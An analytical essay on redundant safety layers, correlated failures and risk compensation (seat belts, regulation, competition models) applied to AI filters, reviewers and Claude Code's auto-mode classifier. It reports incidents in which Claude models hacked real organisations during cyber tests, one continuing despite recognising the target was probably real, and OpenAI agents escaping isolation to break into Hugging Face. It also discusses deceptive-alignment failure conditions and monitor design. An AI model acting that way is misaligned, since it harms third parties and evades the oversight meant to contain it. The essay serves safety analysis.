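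John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Ghanem's explanation is that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

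In this experiment, a typical program failed about 700 times in a million, and a typical pair failed together about 13 times. If failures were independent, a pair would have failed together only about 0.4 times, so the failures were clearly correlated. The second program still prevented about 98% of the first one's failures, so a finding of correlation isn't enough to dismiss a layer.

### Shared failures in AI

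Dung and Mai compare seven ways of making an AI system behave safely against seven conditions that might defeat them. These methods train or design the system itself, so they come before any filter. The cheapest three all work with the training process that AI companies already use:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.
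- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI does the rating.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, such as training on insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
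- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

A company that used all three methods could count three layers of protection but have close to one. Dung and Mai think AI debate and representation engineering would be a better pair. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering should work better under some conditions that would make debate fail. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

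Two researchers made these judgements in what they call an exploratory analysis, and some are shaky. Their table lists a method called iterated amplification as free of problems with deceptive or colluding systems, but they write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both. They also mark each weakness only as present, absent or unclear, which isn't enough to calculate ρ. Their main conclusion, that methods built on the same training process share weaknesses, doesn't depend on these details.

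*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two language models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues adjusted for the agreement expected by chance and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Ghanem also cites two experiments from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's test with AI coding agents, and both found that the agents' programs often failed together.

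This exam result is worrying for a firm that plans to replace its reviewers with a second AI model, or to use one model to check another. But it is only indirect evidence about whether two filters would miss the same harmful requests, and the firm can't use it to calculate how often that would happen. Two models can get an exam question wrong in different ways, whereas two filters that miss a harmful request always make the same mistake, which is to label it harmless.

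Buying the second model from another company may not solve the problem. Ghanem points out that under a widely used engineering standard, a checker counts as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can pass that test while licensing the same model or using different models trained on much the same public data, and so share blind spots that the test doesn't detect. Conventional software that applies fixed rules may complement an AI filter better, at least for the kinds of harm those rules cover.

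Even very different safeguards can fail together if they follow the same flawed instructions. If the firm's policy doesn't mention some new kind of fraud, both the filter and the reviewers will let it through, because nobody trained the filter or told the reviewers to block it.

### What the reviewers catch behind the filter

Shared failures make the firm less safe than multiplying the layers' failure rates suggests, but they also make it easier to justify dropping a layer. In the example with easy and hard requests, two filters let through 829 of 10,000 harmful requests, and removing one lets through another 171. If the failures were independent, two filters would let through 100, and removing one would let through another 900.

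So a critic could rightly argue that the firm's protection is much weaker than it claims, and the firm could rightly reply that this is why it should drop the second filter. If 829 is too many, the firm needs a safeguard that works well on the hard requests, because neither keeping nor dropping the second filter fixes the problem.

For the decision about reviewers, the useful number is the share of the filter's misses that they catch. Call it s. The value of keeping review is then

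a × s × H

where a is the filter's miss rate and H is the harm with no safeguards. When failures are independent, s is the same as the reviewers' overall catch rate, 50%, which gives the 500 requests a year from the original calculation. The reviewers catch half of all harmful requests in every row of this table:

| Share of the filter's misses that reviewers catch | ρ | Get through with both safeguards | Extra if the firm drops review | Cost of review per request stopped |
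|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.27 | 100 | 900 | $2,222 |
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 500 | $4,000 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 800 | 200 | $10,000 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 950 | 50 | $40,000 |
| 0% | 0.33 | 1,000 | 0 | No requests stopped |

The firm's reviewers could therefore be well worth their cost or worth nothing, and the firm couldn't tell which from their overall miss rate. It could also run both safeguards and only barely stay within a limit of 800 harmful requests.

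Measuring s is fairly simple if the firm has a good set of test requests. It could run 1,000 known harmful requests through the filter, collect the 100 or so that get past, and mix them with the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers catch 20 of the 100, s is about 20%, plus or minus roughly eight percentage points. Reviewers shouldn't know that the filter has already passed a request because, as Ghanem notes, someone who sees the machine's result before deciding is no longer an independent check.

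The test's obvious weakness is that the firm can include only the kinds of harmful request it has thought of. If neither the filter nor the reviewers would recognise a new kind of attack, the test's writers may not think of it either. This is a decent reason to give review some credit beyond its measured value, provided that reviewers are free to report things that look wrong even when no rule covers them. Reviewers who only work through the same checklist as the filter deserve less of this extra credit.

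### Can another layer make things worse?

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that a redundant layer can reduce safety, a more serious harm than the wasted money considered so far. He was writing about proposals to put more guards at nuclear facilities.

An extra safeguard can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A security guard might help a thief. If one guard in 100 would do this, a site with 10 guards has about a 10% chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 50 has about a 40% chance. Similarly, an AI firm that hires more reviewers gives more people the chance to leak private messages.

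People may also work less carefully when they know someone else is checking. OpenAI's guidelines would let each of several senior managers veto a training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Each manager might assume another has read the safety case closely. They would also be reading the same document, so an error in it could mislead them all.

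Sagan's other concern is that organisations respond to extra protection by taking more risks. That applies to any safeguard, including the firm's new filter.

His argument is a good reason to check what an extra layer does in practice, but adding one often still reduces the overall failure rate. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of harmful requests. Adding an equally good colleague cuts this to 4% if they fail independently. For the pair to do worse than the original reviewer, each would have to relax enough to miss more than about 45%. Shared failures narrow that margin considerably. If the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5, the pair does worse once each reviewer misses more than about 31%.

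Firms can also guard against carelessness by hiding other people's verdicts from reviewers, planting known harmful requests to see who catches them, and making a named person responsible for each decision. OpenAI's guidelines take the last approach. The senior managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

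The danger that a safeguard will cause harm is harder to generalize about, because it depends on the safeguard. An alarm that only notifies somebody has fewer ways to cause an accident than a system that can shut down a plant. Bridges and colleagues' warning about unnecessary shutdowns applies only to the shutdown system.

### When Anthropic relied on isolation

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a failure that involved several layers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to run in simulated networks with no connection to the internet. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left internet access open, according to Reuters' *Anthropic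 says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

Isolation was the main safeguard, and most of the others were off or ineffective:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Anthropic thought it was in place, but it wasn't |
| The cyber safeguards on released Claude models | Off, as is standard in tests of hacking ability |
| Monitoring of test runs | Did not bring the incidents to Anthropic's attention as they happened |
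| The model's own judgement | Stopped one model, but not the other two |
| The organisations' own detection | Two of the three hadn't noticed before Anthropic contacted them |

Anthropic had to turn off the cyber safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of how well a model can hack. But turning them off made the tests depend more on isolation, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had caught the open connection. An alarm that blocked nothing could have run during the tests without affecting the results.

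The mistake about isolation also weakened the models' own judgement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they took the real systems for part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was probably real but carried on, sometimes reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. An analyst who multiplied separate failure rates for isolation and the model's judgement would have missed that the first failure made the second more likely.

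The three break-ins involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. They happened at a rate that would look excellent as a miss rate. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found all three only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review itself missed a fourth incident, from January, because the first search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The scale makes this result reassuring, but the search relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models, and the research on correlated errors gives reason to expect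 them to share blind spots.

Anthropic says that if its released models behaved this way, their safeguards would add a layer of defence that these incidents lacked. For its own tests, it plans to monitor transcripts better and check its partners' systems more strictly. Monitoring the model's actions complements isolation because it can still work when someone has misconfigured the network.

OpenAI has some evidence that this works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from isolation, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI already knew what the monitor needed to find. A harder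 test came in September, when a model in training got onto the internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Anthropic, which had no comparable alarm, took about seven months to find its January incident.

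## The case that protection leads to more risk-taking

Sagan worries that organisations take more risks once they have extra protection. This worry undermines the assumption that 10,000 harmful requests arrive each year whatever safeguards the firm has. If the filter makes the firm take more risks, for example in choosing whom to serve, more harmful requests will arrive.

People may take more risks when they are protected, which economists often call the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago. In the 1960s the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman tried to measure how these requirements affected the death rate and found signs that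 drivers had started taking more risks.

Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, describes how Peltzman's research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the car safety rules, compared it with the actual rate, and couldn't find any benefit. There were more accidents, but they tended to be less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) describes the result a little differently, as a benefit to people in cars offset by more deaths among people outside them. That would be worse than it sounds, since the seat belts didn't protect pedestrians.

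Drivers can have good reason to take more risks when they are better protected. Driving fast saves time but risks injury, and a seat belt reduces the injury without reducing the time saved, so some drivers will find a higher speed worthwhile. More generally, protection reduces the expected harm from risky behaviour, so people do more of it.

The AI firm could reason the same way. Suppose it could enter a new market worth $3 million a year, but this would bring 100,000 more harmful requests a year, and each one that gets through would cost the firm $500 in refunds and legal fees. With reviewers alone, 50,000 would get through and cost $25 million, so the firm would stay out. With both the filter and the reviewers, 5,000 would get through and cost $2.5 million, so the firm would go in. It would then let through 5,500 harmful requests a year, including 500 from its old customers, compared with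 5,000 before it had the filter.

The firm made a sensible decision by its own accounts, and is $500,000 better off. The people harmed by those requests may not be.

### Risk compensation and crowding out

The new market is an example of risk compensation, in which people or firms take more risks because they are, or feel, better protected. A company might serve more people, release a more capable model, or let a coding agent run unattended for longer.

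Crowding out happens when one party's safety effort leads another to reduce its own. For example, a company that builds apps might spend less on safety because the maker of the underlying model has added a filter. Crowding out can also happen inside a firm, when it drops one team's review because another team's filter makes that review seem unnecessary, even if the firm serves the same customers as before.

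Both reduce the benefit of the filter, and it helps to measure them on one scale:

share of the gain lost = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ expected fall in harm)

The expected fall in harm is the fall the filter would produce if nobody changed their behaviour. If riskier behaviour cancels between 0 and 100% of that fall, the offset is partial. At 100% the offset is full, and the filter has not reduced harm. Above 100%, harm is higher than it was without the filter.

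For the firm, the expected fall is from 5,000 harmful requests with reviewers alone to 500 with both safeguards.

| What happens after the firm adds the filter | Attempts a year | Get through | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 10,000 | 500 | 0% |
| Reviewers get careless and miss 80% | 10,000 | 800 | 7% |
| The firm drops review | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| The firm drops review and attempts double | 20,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
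| The firm drops review and attempts rise fivefold | 50,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| The firm keeps review and enters the new market | 110,000 | 5,500 | 111% |

Crowding out can do only limited harm, because even if the firm gets rid of all its reviewers, the filter is better than they were and the firm is still safer than before. The harm from greater exposure has no such limit. A firm that keeps every safeguard can still lose the filter's entire benefit by growing, so keeping every layer does not guarantee that the firm ends up safer.

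### A model of one firm

A simple model shows how a company could lose more than the whole gain even when it understands the risks perfectly. An AI company decides how capable a system to build and how widely to use it. Call this C, measured so that each extra unit is worth one unit of benefit to the company. S is the amount of safety work that others have already done, which the company takes as given. The system either causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is

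survival = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the company's payoff is C + k; otherwise it is zero. The constant k is the value to the company of deploying nothing, compared with the catastrophe, so it is positive if the company would rather have no AI system than a disaster.

The company chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

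e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Taking the derivative with respect to C and setting it to zero gives

1 − (C + k)/S = 0, that is, C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the company does best by deploying nothing.

When k = 1 and S is 2, the company chooses a C of 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. If safety researchers double S to 4, the company raises C to 3, and survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 47%. If the company had left C at 1, survival would have risen to 78%.

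This happens because the company adds capability, C, until the proportional gain in payoff from an extra unit, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in its chance of survival, 1/S. When safety, S, doubles, that loss halves, so the company keeps adding capability until C + k has also doubled, from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C rises from 1 to 3, which means capability triples when safety doubles.

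If k is 0, meaning the company considers having no AI as bad as a catastrophe, C always equals S and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. More safety work raises survival only if k is negative. With k at −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22% to 29%, which is still below the 37% when k is 0.

These results don't depend entirely on the exponential. For example, if survival is 1 − C²/S and k is 0, the company chooses a C that keeps survival at two thirds for any S. But the results do assume that safety work helps as much with a powerful system as with a weak one. In the main model, doubling S lets the company double C at the same risk. A filter that worked only on the system the company already planned to release would give it much less reason to build a stronger one.

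The company also has to know how good its protection is. If S is 2 but the company believes it is 4, it chooses a C of 3, and its chance of survival is e^(−3/2), or 22%, instead of the 61% it would have if it knew S was 2. An overrated filter is therefore worse than a weak one that the company rates correctly, because the company takes risks to match the protection it thinks it has.

### How much companies are holding back

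The model also puts no limit on how much the company can gain from more capability. Real companies run out of customers, computing power or useful things to do. The next table repeats the example with k = 1 and adds a version in which C can't go above 3.

| Safety work, S | C with no ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
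| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

If there is a limit to how much risk the company wants to take, survival falls at first as protection improves, then recovers. Once the company is doing everything it would want to do if safety were no concern, extra protection no longer leads to more risk-taking, so it makes people safer.

Early improvements in aircraft safety led more people to fly. If planes still crashed as often as the first ones did, almost nobody would board them, and fewer people would die in crashes. Today an airline would gain little from flying more recklessly, so making planes safer mostly reduces deaths.

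One objection to applying the model to AI is that companies may already be going about as fast as they can. If so, they have little caution to give up, and a better filter just reduces harm. A defender of the model can accept that this may have been true of weaker systems, which were not very dangerous and whose development was not slowed much by fear of danger. But a company that could build something enormously valuable and quite dangerous would have a strong reason to hold back, and better protection would then change its decision. OpenAI seems to have shown this kind of restraint in 2026, when it put a major training run on hold over cyber risks. If such a run restarts only because of new safeguards, their benefit has to outweigh the risks of the run.

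Safety work can also make companies more cautious. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may lead a company that underestimates the danger to correct its view, even though the testing itself doesn't make the model safer. The same is true of honestly measuring what a filter misses.

### Competition

Competition gives companies another reason to take more risk when they are better protected. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, each level of safety allows some maximum level of performance, and a company can usually get more of one by giving up some of the other. A breakthrough improves this tradeoff. Companies could then keep the same performance and be safer, but they could also accept more risk and pull ahead of their competitors.

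Modeling Cooperation, a group that built the interactive version with Trager, explains that competition can completely erase the benefit of a safety improvement. But an improvement always reduces risk when companies have reached a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore help most when companies don't care about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. If companies are fairly careful, a small improvement may do nothing, and only a large one is sure to help.

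Modeling Cooperation's competition model gives less reason than the one-firm model to expect that a safety improvement will leave things worse than no improvement at all. In the competition model, that outcome requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race, a combination the group considers highly unlikely in practice. The group also notes that a breakthrough could help researchers push the boundary outwards, in which case companies at the boundary would offset some of the gain.

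*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in more detail. Each company buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one of two equal companies doubles its performance, its chance rises from a half to two thirds. If both double their performance, each still has a one-half chance, but both may now have more dangerous systems.

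Cheaper computing power could help here, because companies can afford to spend more on safety as well. For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues find that it lowers safety when

θ > α/β

where α is how strongly safety responds to spending on safety, β is how strongly performance responds to spending on performance, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that fourfold spending doubles either one, and θ is 1.5. If a company quadruples both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 4^(0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5), which is about 0.71. Odds of 9 to 1 would fall to about 6.4 to 1. With θ at 0.5 they would rise to nearly 13 to 1.

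A firm that saves $2 million by dropping review and spends part of the money on safety could still end up less safe if the rest pays for a system that is much harder to control.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster very unlikely, because a company far ahead of its rivals can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. These results come from solving the model for chosen parameters, and nobody has good measurements of θ for real AI systems, so the results are more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what will happen.

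### When a safety requirement lowers safety

Companies that work together can undo each other's protection too. Often one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the finished product and holds only the second company responsible.

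In their simplest version, the builder first raises safety to some level β₀, and the adapter then raises it to β₁. The product's revenue grows with its final safety, and the two companies share it. Using the numbers from their example and an equal split of revenue, the payoffs are

builder: ½β₁ − β₀²

adapter: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs, which rise steeply as either company does more. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49, the builder realises that the adapter will have to meet it even without help, so the builder adds nothing and lets the adapter pay for everything.

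| Minimum safety level | Builder's contribution | Final safety | Builder's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38, adapter only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49, adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60, adapter only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the builder, 1.00 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but a minimum of 0.38 would reduce the product's safety by almost a quarter. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would. Below 0.375, the builder earns more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe, provided both companies get a share of the revenue.

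They also prove that a minimum at or above the unregulated level can't make the product less safe, even though the builder may still leave most of the work to the adapter, as it does at 0.60. Setting minimums for both companies can work even better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more. The companies wouldn't reach this result without the minimums, because the adapter would be tempted to do less once the builder had paid for its part.

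This crowding out suggests that a regulator should find out how safe products already are before setting a minimum. Requiring every app to have a basic filter could do harm if it gave model makers an excuse to drop better safeguards. But the economic model leaves out a lot. In it, companies know each other's costs exactly, and the builder loses no customers or reputation by doing nothing.

### Seat belts

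Peltzman's estimate has not held up well. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, an early response, reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offset in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, but concluded that the engineering benefits of safer cars seemed to "swamp" it.

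Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset mattered more, estimating that it was large enough to weaken the effect of regulation on total deaths, although their estimate was imprecise. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests of car safety policies have found evidence of offsetting behaviour, but these tests used aggregate data. National totals make it hard to separate the effect of a safety rule from other changes in the same years, such as changes in the economy or the speed limit.

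Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He points out that his critics dispute how much more risk people take when they are protected, not the theory that they take more.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, measured this better by comparing American states that had just passed a seat-belt law with states that hadn't. They could do this because states introduced the laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. The data covered every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and included surveys in which observers stood at junctions and recorded who was wearing a belt.

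They also looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who couldn't benefit from a seat belt. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths among them should rise.

More people died, both inside and outside cars, where more people wore seat belts, but this may not be because belts encourage risk-taking. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so the danger could be causing the belt use. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and a law that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else raised it by about 11.

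Measured this way, each percentage-point increase in seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year and had no significant effect on deaths outside cars. In a smaller set of 17 states over six years, the number of accidents didn't change significantly either.

A finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out some compensation. In one of the two main versions of the analysis, the 95% range runs from about 3% fewer to 2% more deaths outside cars for every 10% increase in belt use. About 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 inside them died each year, so the top of that range means about 100 extra deaths outside cars. The same increase in belt use would have saved about 460 people inside cars, so even then drivers would have cancelled only about a fifth of the gain.

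The seat belt laws saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 people a year, while the official figure was 5,536. Reckless driving is a doubtful explanation for the shortfall, because it should also have killed more pedestrians. The official figure may have been too high. Likewise, a filter could fall short of a firm's expectations because they were too high, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

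Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter kind of law reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But when they weighted states by population, three of four versions linked a switch from the weaker law to the stricter one with more deaths outside cars, as Peltzman would predict. The seat belt evidence therefore fits a small, possibly zero, offset much better than a full one.

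### Racing drivers, medicine caps and HIV pills

Racing drivers seem to behave differently from commuters. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, this fully offset the safety changes, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, also find strong evidence that drivers take more risks when their cars are safer.

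This fits the idea that people respond to protection by taking more risks if danger was holding them back, and more so the more it was. A racing driver has more to gain from driving slightly faster than a commuter does, since it may win the race rather than save a minute. If fear of a crash limits the racing driver's speed, a safer car is a chance to go faster.

People can also become less careful without wanting to take risks. In 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi described a "lulling effect" after the United States required child-resistant caps on aspirin. He found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps, and suggested that parents had become less careful with medicines. Some also left the caps off because they were hard to open. Employees will likewise look for ways around an AI filter that blocks too many harmless requests.

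England's PROUD trial of a drug that prevents HIV let researchers test for compensation. It randomly assigned 544 gay and other men who have sex with men to receive the drug either immediately or a year later, and everyone knew which group they were in. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, while other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both. Later studies outside trials have found some increase in those other infections among people taking the drug. This looks like partial compensation at most, and it mainly affects risks the drug doesn't protect against.

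When a firm evaluates a filter, it can easily miss added harm of a kind the filter doesn't cover. If a filter for weapons-related requests encourages the firm to admit more anonymous users, the extra harm might be fraud, and the filter's statistics would still look excellent.

### Trusting whatever gets through

A partial filter can also change how people treat the material it misses. In experiments, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. They called this the implied truth effect. Readers apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

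Trusting unlabeled headlines more can be reasonable or a bad mistake, depending on how many of the false headlines fact-checkers label. If there are 100 true and 100 false headlines and the checkers label 90 of the false ones, only 10 of the remaining 110 are false, and a reader is right to trust them more. If the checkers label only 20, then 80 of the remaining 180 are false, and a missing label is very weak evidence that a headline is true.

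The same calculation applies to a company whose staff check an AI system's answers. Suppose the system gives 1,000 wrong answers a year and the staff overlook 30% of them, or 300. The company then adds a filter that flags some of the wrong answers, and the staff overlook only 10% of the flagged ones.

If the filter flags 200 wrong answers, the staff overlook 20 of them. The total stays below 300 only if they overlook less than 35% of the other 800, so a small loss of attention, from missing 30% to missing more than 35%, is enough to make the filter harmful. If the filter flags 900, the staff overlook 90 of them, and the total is only 190 even if they stop checking the other 100.

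People are therefore more likely to misplace their trust in a weak filter than in a strong one, even though they have less reason to trust it. Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because headlines without a label no longer looked approved. A company could get some of the same benefit by showing staff which answers the filter has checked and what it checked them for.

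None of these experiments involved people supervising an AI system that had a safety filter, and professional reviewers may behave differently from the public reading headlines. The company could test its own staff fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same answers, telling a random half that a filter has already screened them, and counting the errors each half finds.

### How large an offset to expect

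When a firm adds a filter to an existing service, less careful behavior will most likely offset part of the safety gain. The firm's customers mostly want the same things as before, and most of them may not know the filter exists. Reviewers may pay less attention, but that alone can't cancel the whole gain.

Added risk-taking could plausibly cancel out the filter's entire safety benefit when safety was the main thing stopping the firm from expanding and a rival would take the business if the firm waited. This is especially plausible when the firm builds the filter in order to expand, for instance to release a stronger model behind it. The firm has then planned the increase in exposure, and should include it from the start when calculating how much the filter reduces risk.

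For added risk-taking to outweigh the filter's benefit, exposure or severity has to grow by a larger factor than the filter cuts the miss rate. With the reviewers still in place, attempts would have to rise more than tenfold. That would be a large increase for a service with settled customers, but much less so for one opening to the public for the first time. If a stronger model also does three times as much damage per case, attempts need to rise by only a little more than a factor of three.

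The simplest protection against this is to limit exposure when adding the filter. If the firm accepts at most 1,200 harmful cases a year, it can handle 24,000 attempts with both safeguards, or 12,000 without review. It could record its limit on attempts when it makes the decision, and require a new calculation before exceeding it.

The firm should also wait before concluding that behaviour hasn't changed. Drivers may need years to notice that their cars are safer, and a company may take months to enter a new market. Early figures will then include the filter's benefit but little of the risk-taking that offsets it. The firm could introduce the filter in some regions before others, as happened with state seat-belt laws, and compare how many harmful requests each region receives and how many planted ones its reviewers catch. This comparison wouldn't detect a decision at headquarters to build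 a more dangerous model for every region at once.

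## Replacing human approval with a classifier in coding agents

In August 2026, Anthropic made nearly the same swap that the AI firm is considering. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before most actions. Now an automated classifier makes most of those decisions by default. Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people catch when reviewing them by hand, so there are figures for both the old safeguard and the new one.

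### How Claude Code asked for approval

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions) on a developer's own computer. A bad command can delete a database or publish a password. By default, Claude Code originally had to ask the user for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Anthropic's March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August. The company attributes the high acceptance rates to approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them closely.

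A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read some things closely.

Many users had also bypassed the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In those sessions, a classifier would not be replacing any human review.

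### What auto mode changed

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

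The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It withholds the results because they may contain hostile instructions, for instance from a web page. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives Claude a reason, and Claude looks for a safer way to do the task.

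| Action | Who checked it under the old default | Who checks it in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file inside the project | The user | Nobody |
| Edit to a file outside the project | The user | The classifier |
| Shell command | The user, unless a rule allowed it | The classifier, unless a narrow rule allows it |
| Action that matches an "ask" rule | The user | The user |
| Action that matches a "deny" rule | Claude Code blocks it | Claude Code blocks it |

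Anthropic removed the human check for edits inside the project and did not replace it with the classifier. It reasons that developers can review these edits later using version control, which records changes to the code.

In other respects, auto mode is stricter than what it replaced. It suspends rules that would let Claude run almost anything, such as a rule approving every command that starts with "python". Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks.

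The agent goes back to asking for human approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. At the false-alarm rate Anthropic published in March, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to reach 20 blocks by mistake. If a session reaches 20 blocks much sooner, probably either the agent keeps trying risky actions or the classifier lacks important information about the project.

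### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

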